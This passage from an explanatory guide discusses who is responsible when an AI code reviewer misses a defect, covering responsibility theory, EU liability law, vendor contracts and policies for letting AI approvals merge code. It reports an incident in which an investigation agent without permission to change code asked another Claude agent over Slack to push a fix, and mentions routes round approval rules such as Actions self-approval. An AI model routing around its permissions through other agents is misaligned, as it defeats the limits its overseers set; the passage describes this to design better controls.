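A manager who asks who is responsible for a missed defect might want to know who caused it, who had a duty to catch it, who has to explain it or who has to pay for it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew similar distinctions in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968). The answers can differ, since an insurer may pay for a loss it did nothing to cause, and a reviewer may have to explain an approval that any careful person would have given.

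| | Part in causing the harm | Duty to catch the defect | What they have to explain | Chance of paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Left out the check | Test who can open a picture | Why she left it out | Low for an employee |
| Colleague | Let the code through | Read the code he approves | Why he took three minutes | Low for an employee |
| Administrator | Didn't connect the ownership code | Tell reviewers what the tool can't see | The choice of settings | Low for an employee |
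| Shop | Set the deadline and the workload | Protect customers' pictures | What happened, to customers and regulators | High |
| Vendor | Supplied a tool that missed the defect | Whatever it promised | What the tool can and can't find | Depends on contract and law |

The three employees are unlikely to pay damages because many legal systems hold an employer liable for its staff's careless work. They can still lose a promotion or their colleagues' trust. The AI reviewer isn't in the table because it can only be a cause. It could generate an explanation of its mistake but would face no consequences.

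The author's responsibility is the easiest to establish. She knew what the feature was for, and she could have tested it in a few minutes by logging in as one customer and requesting another's picture. Even if a coding agent wrote the code, she chose to submit it.

The colleague took on a duty when he agreed to review the change, and he fell short of the standards reviewers set themselves. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* asked 239 practitioners how likely they were to accept a change without further explanation once the automated tests had passed. For security-sensitive code such as logins, 8.4% said "likely" or "very likely" if a person had written it, and 5.4% if an AI had. Almost everyone else would presumably have asked a question about the photo code. But they were answering a survey, without the pressure of having five more pull requests to finish by evening.

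Whether the AI reviewer helped cause the leak depends on what the colleague would have done without it. In the earlier example, he found 60% of the defects that the AI missed when he stayed careful, but only 30% when its presence made him less careful. Of 100 such defects, he would therefore let 40 through without the tool and 70 with it. If he would also have found, without the tool, every defect that he finds with it, the tool's share of the 70 is:

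(70 − 40) ÷ 70 ≈ 43%

For any one of these defects, the human reviewer would probably have missed it even without the AI tool. A manager who investigates each one separately could therefore conclude every time that the tool wasn't to blame, even though using it has let through 30 extra defects in total.

The administrator and the shop made the colleague's mistake more likely without touching the code. Nobody had told him that the tool couldn't check who owned a picture, and the shop gave him one evening for six reviews. If the manager asks only who approved the change, she will leave both conditions in place for the next change.

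### Being answerable to a colleague and to a machine

People's sense of responsibility affects how carefully they work, and it may change when a machine does the reviewing. Alami, Jensen and Ernst (2025) studied this in two stages in *Accountability in Code Review*. They interviewed 16 software engineers in October 2023 and January 2024. Twelve of these interviews came from an earlier project, which Alami and Ernst reported in *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024). That project also covered accountability for deadlines and security, while the new analysis focused on code quality.

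The interviewees gave four internal reasons for feeling accountable for their code: personal standards, professional integrity, pride in the work and reputation. One said she cared more about her professional image than her salary, because a good image would eventually raise her salary.

In February 2024 the researchers ran four online focus groups with 23 developers. Participants spent the first hour reviewing Python code in assigned roles, such as a junior reviewing a senior colleague's work. They then spent an hour discussing ChatGPT's reviews of code that 18 of them had written.

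In the human reviews, authors started out feeling personally accountable for their code, but once others had reviewed it, both they and the reviewers described responsibility as shared. One participant said that after he approved a change, he was "on the line" along with its author. Authors also set aside some of their pride to accept criticism.

Participants didn't extend this shared responsibility to ChatGPT. One said that if a language model reviewed her code, she would be the only person responsible, because nobody can hold the model accountable. Alami and colleagues say participants reacted this way because a review by ChatGPT involves no reciprocity, human contact or chance to earn the reviewer's recognition, and because they didn't trust it enough. Poor reviews don't seem to explain the reaction, since participants generally praised the quality of ChatGPT's feedback.

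Alami and colleagues found a similar pattern in their later interviews about engagement in review. They first interviewed the 20 engineers in September 2024, and 15 returned in August 2025 to discuss new ChatGPT reviews tailored to their preferences. Accountability among peers worked like a social contract in which everyone expected to correct others and accept correction, but with the model it became individual and self-imposed. One engineer said he would have "no one to blame but myself" if he used ChatGPT for a task and things went wrong.

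It isn't clear whether AI review makes people more or less careful. An author who feels solely responsible may check her code again, and some participants said they always verified what ChatGPT told them. Others expected to feel less accountable because no reputation was at stake. Neither study counted defects, so we can't tell from them which reaction matters more.

The studies also differ from the shop's case because the researchers asked ChatGPT for the reviews and showed them to the code's authors. No bot commented unasked, and no colleague had to approve the change afterwards. At the shop, the author is still answerable to a colleague. The danger is that both of them count the AI as a third reviewer that has shared the work, even though it can't be held responsible. The interviews make this plausible, but the researchers didn't test it.

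### Can a missed defect be nobody's responsibility?

Some philosophers think that learning machines can do harm for which no person is responsible. Andreas Matthias called this *The Responsibility Gap* in a 2004 paper. His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough knowledge and control to foresee it and act differently.
2. A learning machine's behaviour comes partly from its training and experience, and its makers don't specify it line by line.
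3. The maker and the operator therefore can't predict or control everything it does.
4. So there are some harms for which neither of them is responsible.
5. The machine can't be responsible either, so nobody is.

The second step fits the AI reviewer well. No engineer at the vendor decided that it should overlook missing permission checks in photo apps, and another run of the same model might have caught this one. The third step is also true of this particular miss. But that isn't enough to support the argument, because people can often foresee a kind of mistake without knowing when it will happen. Everyone involved could have known that AI reviewers miss defects and that this one couldn't read the ownership code, so they could have kept other safeguards in place without predicting this miss.

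The conclusion doesn't follow in the photo case anyway, because people also had control over the change. The author could have tested the code, and the colleague could have refused to approve it. The responsibility gap would be harder to close if an AI's approval alone were enough to merge the change. The shop's trained filter comes closest to that, but somebody still chose to switch it on and let it run unchecked.

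The photo case looks more like what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Several people each contributed a little to the leak, and each can point to someone else who could have prevented it. The author relied on review, the colleague on the AI and the tests, and the administrator on the colleague. Several people had some control, unlike in a responsibility gap, where nobody has enough. The shop can deal with this by dividing the duties in advance.

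Blame may also fall on one person who doesn't deserve all of it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The human nearest to the failure takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. In her account, public blame centred on the operators, although the design of the automated systems had limited what they could understand and do.

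The colleague could easily become a crumple zone, because the platform records his name beside the approval but doesn't show the deadline or the unconnected repository. But Elish describes people with limited control over a system, and he had some control, since he could have read the code for longer, asked a question or declined to approve. How well the description fits depends on whether he had time to read the code properly, could find out what the AI had and hadn't checked, and could have held up the campaign without being punished for it. If none of these was true, his approval was close to a formality and most of the blame belongs higher up. If he had a free afternoon and clicked "Approve" without reading the code, he was careless. Automation bias is an intermediate case, because it makes his mistake easier to understand but still leaves him a choice.

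Those who reject the responsibility gap reply that whoever uses a tool keeps the duty the tool is meant to help with. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), the philosopher Deborah Johnson similarly argued that a gap isn't inevitable, because people decide how to design, use and answer for such systems. On this view, the shop remains responsible because it chose the AI reviewer, benefits from the time saved, decides how much human checking remains and can switch the tool off at any time. It owed its customers protection before it bought the tool, and the purchase didn't cancel that duty.

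A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's website chatbot had misinformed a passenger about refunds on bereavement fares, and the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. The case is only loosely analogous to a missed review comment, since it concerned what a company told a customer, but the reasoning about delegation also applies to AI reviewers.

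This reply works well for the duties to protect customers and to pay, but when the manager wants an explanation, a particular person at the shop has to give it. The reply also risks understating the vendor's responsibility. The vendor may know from its own tests how often the tool misses permission checks, while the shop can only guess. If the vendor kept quiet about a known weakness, or advertised the tool as a replacement for security review, it would share responsibility for the shop's misplaced trust in the tool.

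### The author owns the change

Many practitioners start from the rule that whoever opens a pull request is responsible for it. Bakker (2026), in *How (not) to use AI for pull requests and code reviews*, argues that this holds however much of the work an agent did. The person opening the pull request doesn't have to know every line, but must test the change and understand its risks and how it affects the program's behaviour. Bakker accepts review agents on pull requests but objects to people submitting unfinished work and leaving the agent to sort it out. He would rather they run a coding agent on the change before opening the pull request.

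Bakker also thinks that colleagues shouldn't have to check whether someone did her job. The author should tell them which decisions she wants help with, and a team with enough trust and automated testing can merge routine changes without further review. In the photo case, this would make it obvious who has to explain the leak. But the author left out the check because the problem hadn't occurred to her, so she probably wouldn't have known to ask a question that might have helped, such as "Can anyone think of a way to reach another customer's pictures?" Giving one person full ownership makes it easier to say who answers for a defect, but it can also leave fewer people looking for it.

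Open-source projects have begun to write down who is responsible for contributions made with AI. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) analysed 281 policies on AI in popular projects. Of these, 122 (43.4%) make contributors responsible for what they submit, and the other 159 give no guidance on accountability. The policy of Mastodon, a social network, states that "The human contributor is the sole party responsible for the contribution."

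Human involvement is a more common requirement. About two-thirds of the policies (189) call for a high level of it, such as reviewing and testing the code or answering questions about it. Rust-analyzer, which helps code editors analyze Rust programs, calls for "a human in the loop who understands the work produced by AI".

Disclosure rules are often vague. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), 51% of the policies studied required contributors to disclose their use of AI, and 74% required human involvement. Some asked for disclosure only if the AI's part was "significant" or "meaningful", without defining either word. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, the study found policies in only 118 of the 1,000 GitHub projects with the most stars.

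These policies cover what people contribute. A rule like Mastodon's, which makes the contributor the "sole party" responsible, settles who answers for a change an AI helped write. It fits less well when an AI reviewer has passed the change. The contributor may be a stranger who didn't choose the tool, can't see its settings and has no say over whether the change merges. Taking "sole party" literally would excuse the project's maintainers, who control all three. A fairer rule might hold the contributor responsible for the code, the maintainer who merges it responsible for that decision, and whoever set up the AI reviewer responsible for its settings.

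Reviewers also take on extra work because of other people's choices. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 77.8% of respondents had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects. The paper uses "reviewability debt" for the missing explanations, tests and ownership that reviewers have to make up for. Many respondents had started to hand this work back to the author. Before reviewing an AI-written change, 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code, and 32.2% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. In the companion paper by Rahman and colleagues, 29.3% said unclear ownership would make them pause their review of an AI-written change, compared with 14.6% for a human-written one.

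Both surveys concern AI as an author, but an unprompted AI reviewer can create similar burdens. The colleague reviewing the code didn't choose the tool, yet he has to read its comments, work out what it missed and sign off on the result. If his employer also cuts his reviewing time because the AI is supposed to help, he is just as responsible for the review but less able to do it well.

When a change gets no human review, whoever merges it has nobody to share the blame with for a missed defect, whatever an AI reviewer said about it. Agarwal and colleagues collected several positions on AI review, including the view that teams can hand review over to AI entirely. Their data from public GitHub projects show that in mid-2025 more than half of the merged pull requests from coding agents had received no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for pull requests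 written by people.

### What European law requires

The informal ownership rules that decide who must explain a defect inside a project don't decide who compensates the customers. In the European Union, the shop would probably face a privacy claim first. The General Data Protection Regulation requires it to protect customers' personal data with appropriate security and normally to report a breach to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, that the organisation holding the data must prove its security was appropriate. The shop could offer the AI review as evidence, but the record of a three-minute approval on the same page could weaken its case.

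Claims over the deleted pictures could come under the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, if the shop releases its app in January 2027. The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which was also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. The 1985 directive still covers older products.

The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. The injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anybody was careless. The shop therefore couldn't defend itself by saying it had used a good AI reviewer and followed its advice. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include the pull request and its comments. It can also presume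 a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right.

The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. The customer who lost his holiday pictures may have a claim, unless he can get them back free of charge, for example from a copy the shop kept. The customer whose pictures a stranger saw would have to rely on privacy law, because an invasion of privacy doesn't by itself trigger liability under the directive. Purely financial losses, such as those from a week of wrong tax, don't either.

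The vendor of the AI reviewer might also be liable, but this is less certain. The directive extends liability to makers of defective components, meaning items that a manufacturer integrates into a product or connects with it. An AI reviewer doesn't seem to be a component, because it helps to build the app but isn't part of it. It is itself a software product, however, so a customer could try to argue that it was defective and caused the loss. The customer would have to show that it was less safe than people are entitled to expect, which is difficult for a tool that everyone knows is fallible. The shop can't claim under the directive, because only natural persons can. In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability, for cases in which somebody was at fault, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

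The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security duties for companies that make connected hardware and software. It would probably cover the shop's app and the server code behind it, though not an ordinary shop website. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, protect their products from unauthorised access, test and review security regularly, and take care with third-party components. They also mustn't release a product with known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit.

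The word "known" could matter for AI review. A missing permission check isn't a known vulnerability if nobody has noticed it. But if the AI reviewer had warned about it and the colleague had dismissed the comment, the shop would find it harder to claim ignorance. Unasked comments leave a written record of warnings. That record may help protect customers, but it could also be used against a company that lets the warnings pile up unread.

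One part of the act has applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Breaches of the act's main duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the money doesn't go to customers. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), a survey of 100 developers at five companies, lists the act among the developments starting to affect how teams review code.

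Both laws mostly exempt volunteers. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and the Cyber Resilience Act makes a similar exception. If a volunteer project's AI reviewer fails to flag a missing permission check, and the shop builds the project's code into its app, the shop is responsible to its customers.

Neither law deals specifically with tools that review code, so all of this applies general rules to a new situation. The directive applies only to products released after 9 December 2026, and most of the Cyber Resilience Act's duties begin a year later, so it will be some time before a court rules under either law on a defect that an AI reviewer missed.

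### What the vendor's terms leave to the customer

Whether the shop can recover part of its loss from the vendor depends mainly on their contract. Software vendors usually disclaim most of this responsibility. GitHub's general Terms of Service, for example, have long offered the service "as is", without any warranty that it is free of errors or that the information it provides is accurate. They also exclude liability for indirect losses and lost data. In its documentation, GitHub has also warned that Copilot may not find every problem in a pull request, and has told users to add a human review. Large customers often negotiate their own contracts, so a particular team's terms may differ.

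Many business contracts also cap what the vendor pays, often at the fees from the previous 12 months. Suppose the shop pays €6,000 a year for its AI reviewer and the leak costs it €80,000 in compensation, legal advice and repairs. Even if it could prove that the vendor had broken the contract, it would recover at most:

6,000 ÷ 80,000 = 7.5%

It would probably struggle to prove even that, because a vendor doesn't break its promise by missing a defect if it never promised to find them all. Such terms bind only the two companies. The Product Liability Directive prevents companies from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, so the shop couldn't escape the claim over the lost pictures with a disclaimer in its own app.

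The low cap may be fair, because the vendor can't see how valuable the customers' pictures are or how many people will check the code after its tool, and it would have to charge far more to cover every possible leak. But the cap leaves the shop with nearly all the financial risk of a tool whose miss rate it doesn't know. Before it reduces human review, the shop could ask the vendor how often the tool misses permission checks and get the answer written into the contract. If the vendor refuses, the shop should assume that it will pay for the misses itself.

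## Should an AI's approval be enough to merge a change?

The AI reviewer had already rated the photo code ready when the colleague spent three minutes on it and approved it. The manager could fairly ask what the colleague's approval added. If the shop treated the AI's approval as enough, such changes could merge without the colleague's review, but the author would then have been the only person with a chance to ask who could open the pictures.

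### What an approval unlocks

On GitHub, an approval is a review with the status "Approve", stored under the reviewer's account. Branch protection counts only approvals from accounts with write access to the repository. A developer normally clicks the merge button herself. If she turns on auto-merge, GitHub merges the change as soon as it meets the last condition, so the last approval is in effect the decision to merge.

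GitHub doesn't let authors approve their own pull requests, but they can get round this by using a program's account. For example, GitHub Actions, the service that runs a project's scripts, could submit approvals, so an author could write a script that approved her own change. In 2022 GitHub added a setting to prevent this, but left approvals by Actions switched on to avoid breaking existing scripts. Organisations that wanted the protection had to turn those approvals off.

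A similar rule covers code that Copilot writes when asked. According to GitHub's *Review Copilot output*, approval from the developer who requested the change doesn't count towards the required approvals, and another reviewer has to approve it.

Copilot originally commented on changes but never approved them, according to an older version of GitHub's *Using Copilot code review*. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let its approvals count toward merging, but this option is off by default, unlike the setting for Actions. GitHub cancels Copilot's approval when someone pushes new code, as it does with a person's.

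### From comments to approvals

Anthropic made the same move a little later. When it launched Code Review in March 2026, Help Net Security reported that the agents did not approve pull requests. They couldn't block them either, because Anthropic set the check to always finish with a neutral result. On 23 November, according to its *Articles* page, Anthropic introduced Claude Ship, which combines Code Review with two new agents. One of them, Claude Approvals, can approve pull requests. The other, PR Steward, fixes failing checks and responds to review comments but can't approve or merge.

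Several companies had already built approvers for their own code. Cloudflare reported in April that its system approves clean changes and blocks those with serious problems. It calls the AI review an initial pass, so a colleague may still read the change afterwards. Some of the blocks enforce written engineering standards, as Cloudflare explains in *How Cloudflare enforces engineering standards using AI*. When a standard is new, the reviewer only recommends following it. Once Cloudflare starts enforcing it, the reviewer withholds approval or blocks the merge if a change breaks a rule marked "MUST". The delay gives developers time to adapt and Cloudflare time to find mistakes in the rules before they stop anyone's work.

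*How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes a system at Customer.io, a messaging software company. The system approves changes within set thresholds and passes the rest to people. Intercom, which makes customer service software, and Rewind, which backs up other companies' data, have published longer accounts of their own systems.

### What the policy file decides

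Claude Approvals turns on in a repository once its default branch contains a policy file. The team writes the policy in plain language and can base its decisions on Code Review's findings or on the team's own classifiers, according to Help Net Security. A classifier at the shop might be "changes how the shop calculates a price". Claude would compare each pull request with that description, and the policy could require a person's approval for any that matched.

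*Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* (Spargo, 2026) gives more detail, though the article was partly AI-written and is best treated with caution. In Anthropic's internal system, documentation changes may need no human approval once the automated checks pass, ordinary product changes may need one, and the riskiest may need two. A policy can also specify whether the change's author counts as one of the approvers. The shop should make sure she doesn't, because otherwise a change could get its one human approval without any other person looking at it.

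To make Claude's decision binding, an administrator adds it to the branch protection rules. If the team still requires a person to approve every change, Claude can only hold up a merge. Its approval becomes sufficient when the team drops that requirement and relies on the policy to determine when a person must review. The Tech Portal, citing the documentation, reports that with auto-merge and a suitable policy, a change can then go from pull request to merged code without any human action.

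Dropping the fixed rule replaces a check that software can do reliably, counting one approval, with a judgement about whether a change affects a price. Suppose an author removes the standard tax category from the catalogue file. No line in the diff mentions a price, so Claude might treat the change as routine, although every product could now show the wrong tax.

Rewind leaves less to interpretation. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes Rewind's reviewer, Diff Vader, in which more than a dozen specialist agents produce findings and an ordinary program turns them into a verdict. The program follows a list of paths that always need human review, including those for logins, permissions, encryption and the rules on who may approve future changes. An AI drafted the list for each repository, and people then corrected it. An engineer can trace why a change got through by reading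 a configuration file and a few hundred lines of code, although the findings still came from a model.

A list of paths would miss the catalogue file too, unless somebody had thought to include it. The shop could use both methods and have a person review any change that either one flags. This would send more harmless changes to the colleague, but a risky one would skip human review only if both methods missed it.

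The policy file needs protection as well. Claude Approvals looks for its policy on the default branch, so a pull request presumably can't change the rules for its own review, whereas it can change the instructions Copilot follows when reviewing it. An author could still loosen the policy in one pull request and benefit in the next, so a named person should have to approve any change to the file.

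### Trying it before it counts

Claude Approvals has an observe-only mode that reports what it would have decided without approving anything. Anthropic recommends that most customers start there, and warns that the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues", as ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* reports. Even in this mode, a policy that relies on Claude's review triggers a paid Code Review.

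During a trial, the most informative cases are those in which Claude would have approved a change and a person then found a serious fault in it. A trial with no such cases is encouraging, but it has to be long. Suppose the shop merges 50 changes a week and Claude would approve 15 of them. After 20 weeks it would have approved 300, and if none of these turned out to be harmful, the highest failure rate that still fits the result at the usual 95% level is:

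1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

After nearly five months without a failure, the shop still couldn't rule out that one in every hundred approvals would be harmful. That rate may be acceptable for spelling corrections, but not for changes to permission checks.

Rewind moved much faster. It ran Diff Vader for a week without letting its verdicts count, then let them count in some of its repositories, and North reported the results a week later. The bot found about 40% of pull requests fit to approve, and nobody had linked a revert or an incident to one that it approved. North calls these numbers directional. Rewind was merging about 40 pull requests a day, so over ten working days the bot would have passed roughly 160. By the same calculation, the true failure rate could still be almost 2%, and some faults take longer than two weeks to appear.

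Rewind also reports that when a person reviewed a change the bot had approved, the two agreed about 99% of the time. That doesn't show the reviews were careful, since a person who approved every change without reading it would have agreed every time. The figure would be stronger evidence if the reviewers hadn't seen the bot's verdict and the study had included some changes with deliberately added faults.

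### Why a person's approval may add little

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* starts from the claim that people can no longer properly review all the code that agents produce, so they either let the queue grow or approve changes after only glancing at the diff. AI now approves over 19% of Intercom's pull requests with no human reviewer.

The colleague's three-minute review of the photo code fits this description. Some of the reviews that Zhong and colleagues studied, in which an agent posted a summary and a person added one short comment, may fit it too. Requiring an approval that nobody has time to give properly can be worse than requiring none, because everyone else assumes that someone has read the code.

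Intercom adds that people had approved all the product changes that caused its past outages. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if people approved every change in those years, they also approved every change that worked. Intercom's much lower revert rate for AI-authored code doesn't show whether AI approval is enough either, since it compares changes by who wrote them rather than who approved them, and people may have kept the harder changes for themselves.

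Its best evidence is a single example. In a test on old pull requests, the agent objected to a one-line change to on-screen text. The engineers assumed the agent was wrong, but the new text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code, which few people would have checked. The example also suggests that changes to text aren't always safe.

The argument is most convincing for routine changes. Many of the changes Rewind's bot approves are updates to the company's own libraries. Each release leads to dozens of one-line pull requests, and the library's tests have already run. A person who reads the 30th of these is unlikely to find a problem.

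Supporters also hope that AI approval will free people to study the risky changes. This may help less than they expect. Suppose the colleague has 6 hours a week for 20 pull requests, 8 of them routine. If he used to give every change the same time, handing over the 8 would raise his time on each of the others from 18 minutes to 30. But if he was already skimming the routine ones in 3 minutes each, the other 12 were getting 28 minutes:

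(360 − 8 × 3) ÷ 12 = 28

He would save only 2 minutes per approval. The more cursory his approvals were, the less time the shop would save by dropping them. The main benefit would be that routine changes no longer wait for him.

Approval under a written policy also leaves a better record than a person's click. Rewind stores the findings, the risk rating and the reasons for each approval, while the shop knows only that the colleague approved the photo code that evening. If a policy is too lax, the manager can see which line to edit and list every earlier change that line allowed.

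### One model on both sides

Coding agents now write many pull requests, and an agent may also review its own. In Zhong and colleagues' sample, agents opened 928 conversations about agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own pull request.

Vendors are making it easier for the same AI to open a pull request and review it. Since August 2026, GitHub has let Copilot automatically review pull requests that Copilot's own coding agent opens. Anthropic's new "/ship" command has Claude open a pull request, review it and fix the problems it finds.

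A second review by the same model can still help, because separate runs can find different defects. How much it helps depends on whether the model misses the same defects each time. Suppose an agent's changes contain 20 serious defects, and a review by the same model finds half of them on average. If the misses are random, one review leaves 10 defects and a second leaves 5. But if the model always finds the same 10, the second review finds nothing new. The model would score 50% in both cases on a test that runs one review per change.

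Using an AI reviewer from another vendor should help, but perhaps not much, because models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of four-option test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, they would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. These were exam-style questions, so the 60% can't be applied directly to code review.

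Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same errors into models' own answers and into text from a user. Models were much less likely to correct an error in their own answer. A review agent that starts afresh receives the code as input, more like the user's text, so separating it from the coding agent should reduce this problem. Separating the agents won't correct a mistaken belief they share, such as that every product has a tax category.

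Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, puts the case for separation more strongly in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, arguing that narrowly focused review agents "do not share biases and blindspots". This is plausible for errors that come from an agent's instructions or from misleading text that only one agent has read, but doubtful for errors that come from the model if all the agents run on the same one.

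Clinton also describes a failure to keep agents' permissions separate at Anthropic. An agent that investigates incidents had no permission to change code, but after a model upgrade it asked another Claude agent over Slack to push a fix. A human review stopped the change. Anthropic concluded that limits on an agent have to include which other agents it can reach. If an AI had done that review, stopping the change would have depended on a third agent refusing what the second had agreed to.

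Clinton says Anthropic's current automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. The earlier review process had missed all of these bugs, so the estimate supports adding AI review. But AI review would still have missed about two-thirds of them, which is little reason to rely on it alone for the kinds of change that cause incidents.

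Even when an AI's approval is correct, no colleague has learned how the code works.

### What auditors ask for

The shop takes card payments, so its payment code may fall under PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. Version 4.0.1 allows companies to review code manually, automatically or both. For a manual review, the reviewer has to know about secure coding and can't be the author, and management has to approve the code before release. "Authorized parties" also have to approve changes to live systems, and the company has to document their approval. An AI can therefore carry out a review under the standard, but the rules on approval seem to be written for people and don't mention AI reviewers. The shop should ask its assessor before it lets an AI approve payment code.

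SOC 2 is an auditor's report on a company's controls, which business customers often ask to see. The criteria require the company to authorise, test and approve changes, but they don't set a number of human reviewers. The company describes its own controls, and the auditor checks whether it follows them. If the company has stated that a second developer approves every change, merging a change on an AI's approval alone breaks the company's own rule, even if the criteria allow it.

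Before expanding AI approval, Intercom involved its auditors, Schellman, to confirm that the process and its records met SOC 2 and several other standards. Rewind prepared a document matching each control to its evidence, and a risk assessment of 13 ways the system could fail, including a malicious change, stolen credentials and a model upgrade that worsens the bot's judgement. These accounts, which come from the companies themselves, suggest that an auditor can accept AI approval, but not that any standard endorses it.

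Auditors also look for separation of duties, meaning that nobody can both make a change and release it alone. Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a lesson for companies that use Claude, warns that requiring one approval on GitHub doesn't ensure this, because a bot's approval can count. It recommends setting GitHub to require approval from a code owner, someone listed in a repository file as responsible for particular paths. Every path needs an owner, and every owner should be a person. The team should also turn off the option to bypass the rules and cancel approvals after each push, so that an agent can't add code to a change someone has already approved. Agents mustn't be able to use a code owner's credentials, or they could approve changes in that person's name.

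According to the lesson, duties are separate only if a person has to approve the change. A team that follows this advice for every path can't use Claude Approvals in place of a human approver. At Rewind, a bot can approve a pull request that an agent wrote, but a person has to click the merge button and is then accountable for the change. An auditor can therefore identify who is accountable, but that person may not have read the code. If she also asked the agent for the change, no independent person has checked it.

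### A policy for five changes

Companies disagree about whether an AI should judge a change's risk by its size. Intercom's agent doesn't approve large pull requests, which encourages developers to split them up. North argues that size is almost useless for judging risk. A 12-line change that adds an index to a very large database table can stop the whole service, while 3,000 lines regenerated by a program may be harmless. The two positions are compatible if the AI uses size only as an upper limit on what it can approve. A huge change is hard for anyone to check, but a small one can still be dangerous, as the shop's eight-line tax change shows.

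The team could instead sort changes by how much harm a mistake would do, whether the tests would reveal it, and whether anyone could undo it.

| Change | What a mistake could do | Who must approve | Who answers for the decision to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the spelling on a help page | Confuse a few customers | The AI reviewer | The author |
| Update the shop's own date library | Break a page, which the tests should reveal | The AI reviewer, once all tests pass | The developer who merges it |
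| Rearrange the recommendations panel | Hide products until someone reverses the change | One colleague | That colleague |
| Change the tax lookup | Charge the wrong tax for weeks | The developer who maintains the tax code | That developer |
| Change who can open customers' pictures | Expose private pictures for good | Two people, one of them the security lead | The security lead |

The author remains responsible for her code in every row. In the first two, the manager is also accountable because she owns the policy. If a library update breaks the checkout, the manager has to explain why the shop let it merge without a second person reviewing it. She can't leave that explanation to the AI reviewer or to a colleague who never saw the change.

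Each row needs limits. The shop makes promises to customers in a help page about refunds, so a colleague should approve changes to it. An update to an outside library also needs a person's approval, because it could contain malicious code that the shop's tests probably wouldn't detect. If one pull request corrects a spelling mistake and alters the tax lookup, the stricter rule should apply to all of it. The AI should sort changes by the code itself rather than the author's description, since an author may sincerely but wrongly call a change a "small tidy-up".

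Under this policy, two people would have reviewed the photo code, and the AI's rating wouldn't have counted. That might not have protected the pictures if both reviewers had been as rushed as the colleague was. To catch this kind of fault, Anthropic also tests rules such as "user A can never read user B's data", and this testing triggers extra manual reviews. The shop could write an automatic test that logs in as one customer and requests another's picture, and run it on every change, however busy people were.

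Auto-merge should stay off for changes that an agent wrote, even in the first two rows. Before merging, the developer who asked for the change could add one sentence on what she tested. This takes little time, and it is harder to write that sentence without looking at the change than to click a button. Somebody should also be able to stop the agents. Spargo reports that at Anthropic, a cycle of automated reviews and repairs once ran for more than 50 rounds overnight before the responsible developer ended it.

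The manager then has to find out whether the AI is approving changes that it shouldn't. Anthropic has people check a sample of automated approvals, chosen with more weight on risky changes. A small random sample would reveal frequent mistakes but not rare ones. If 2 of 100 AI-approved changes needed a person, a random sample of 10 would miss both about 81% of the time:

(90 ÷ 100) × (89 ÷ 99) ≈ 0.81

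The shop might therefore read every library update that touches the checkout and only a few of the spelling corrections. If a reader finds a change that a person should have approved, the manager can start requiring a colleague's approval for that kind of change.
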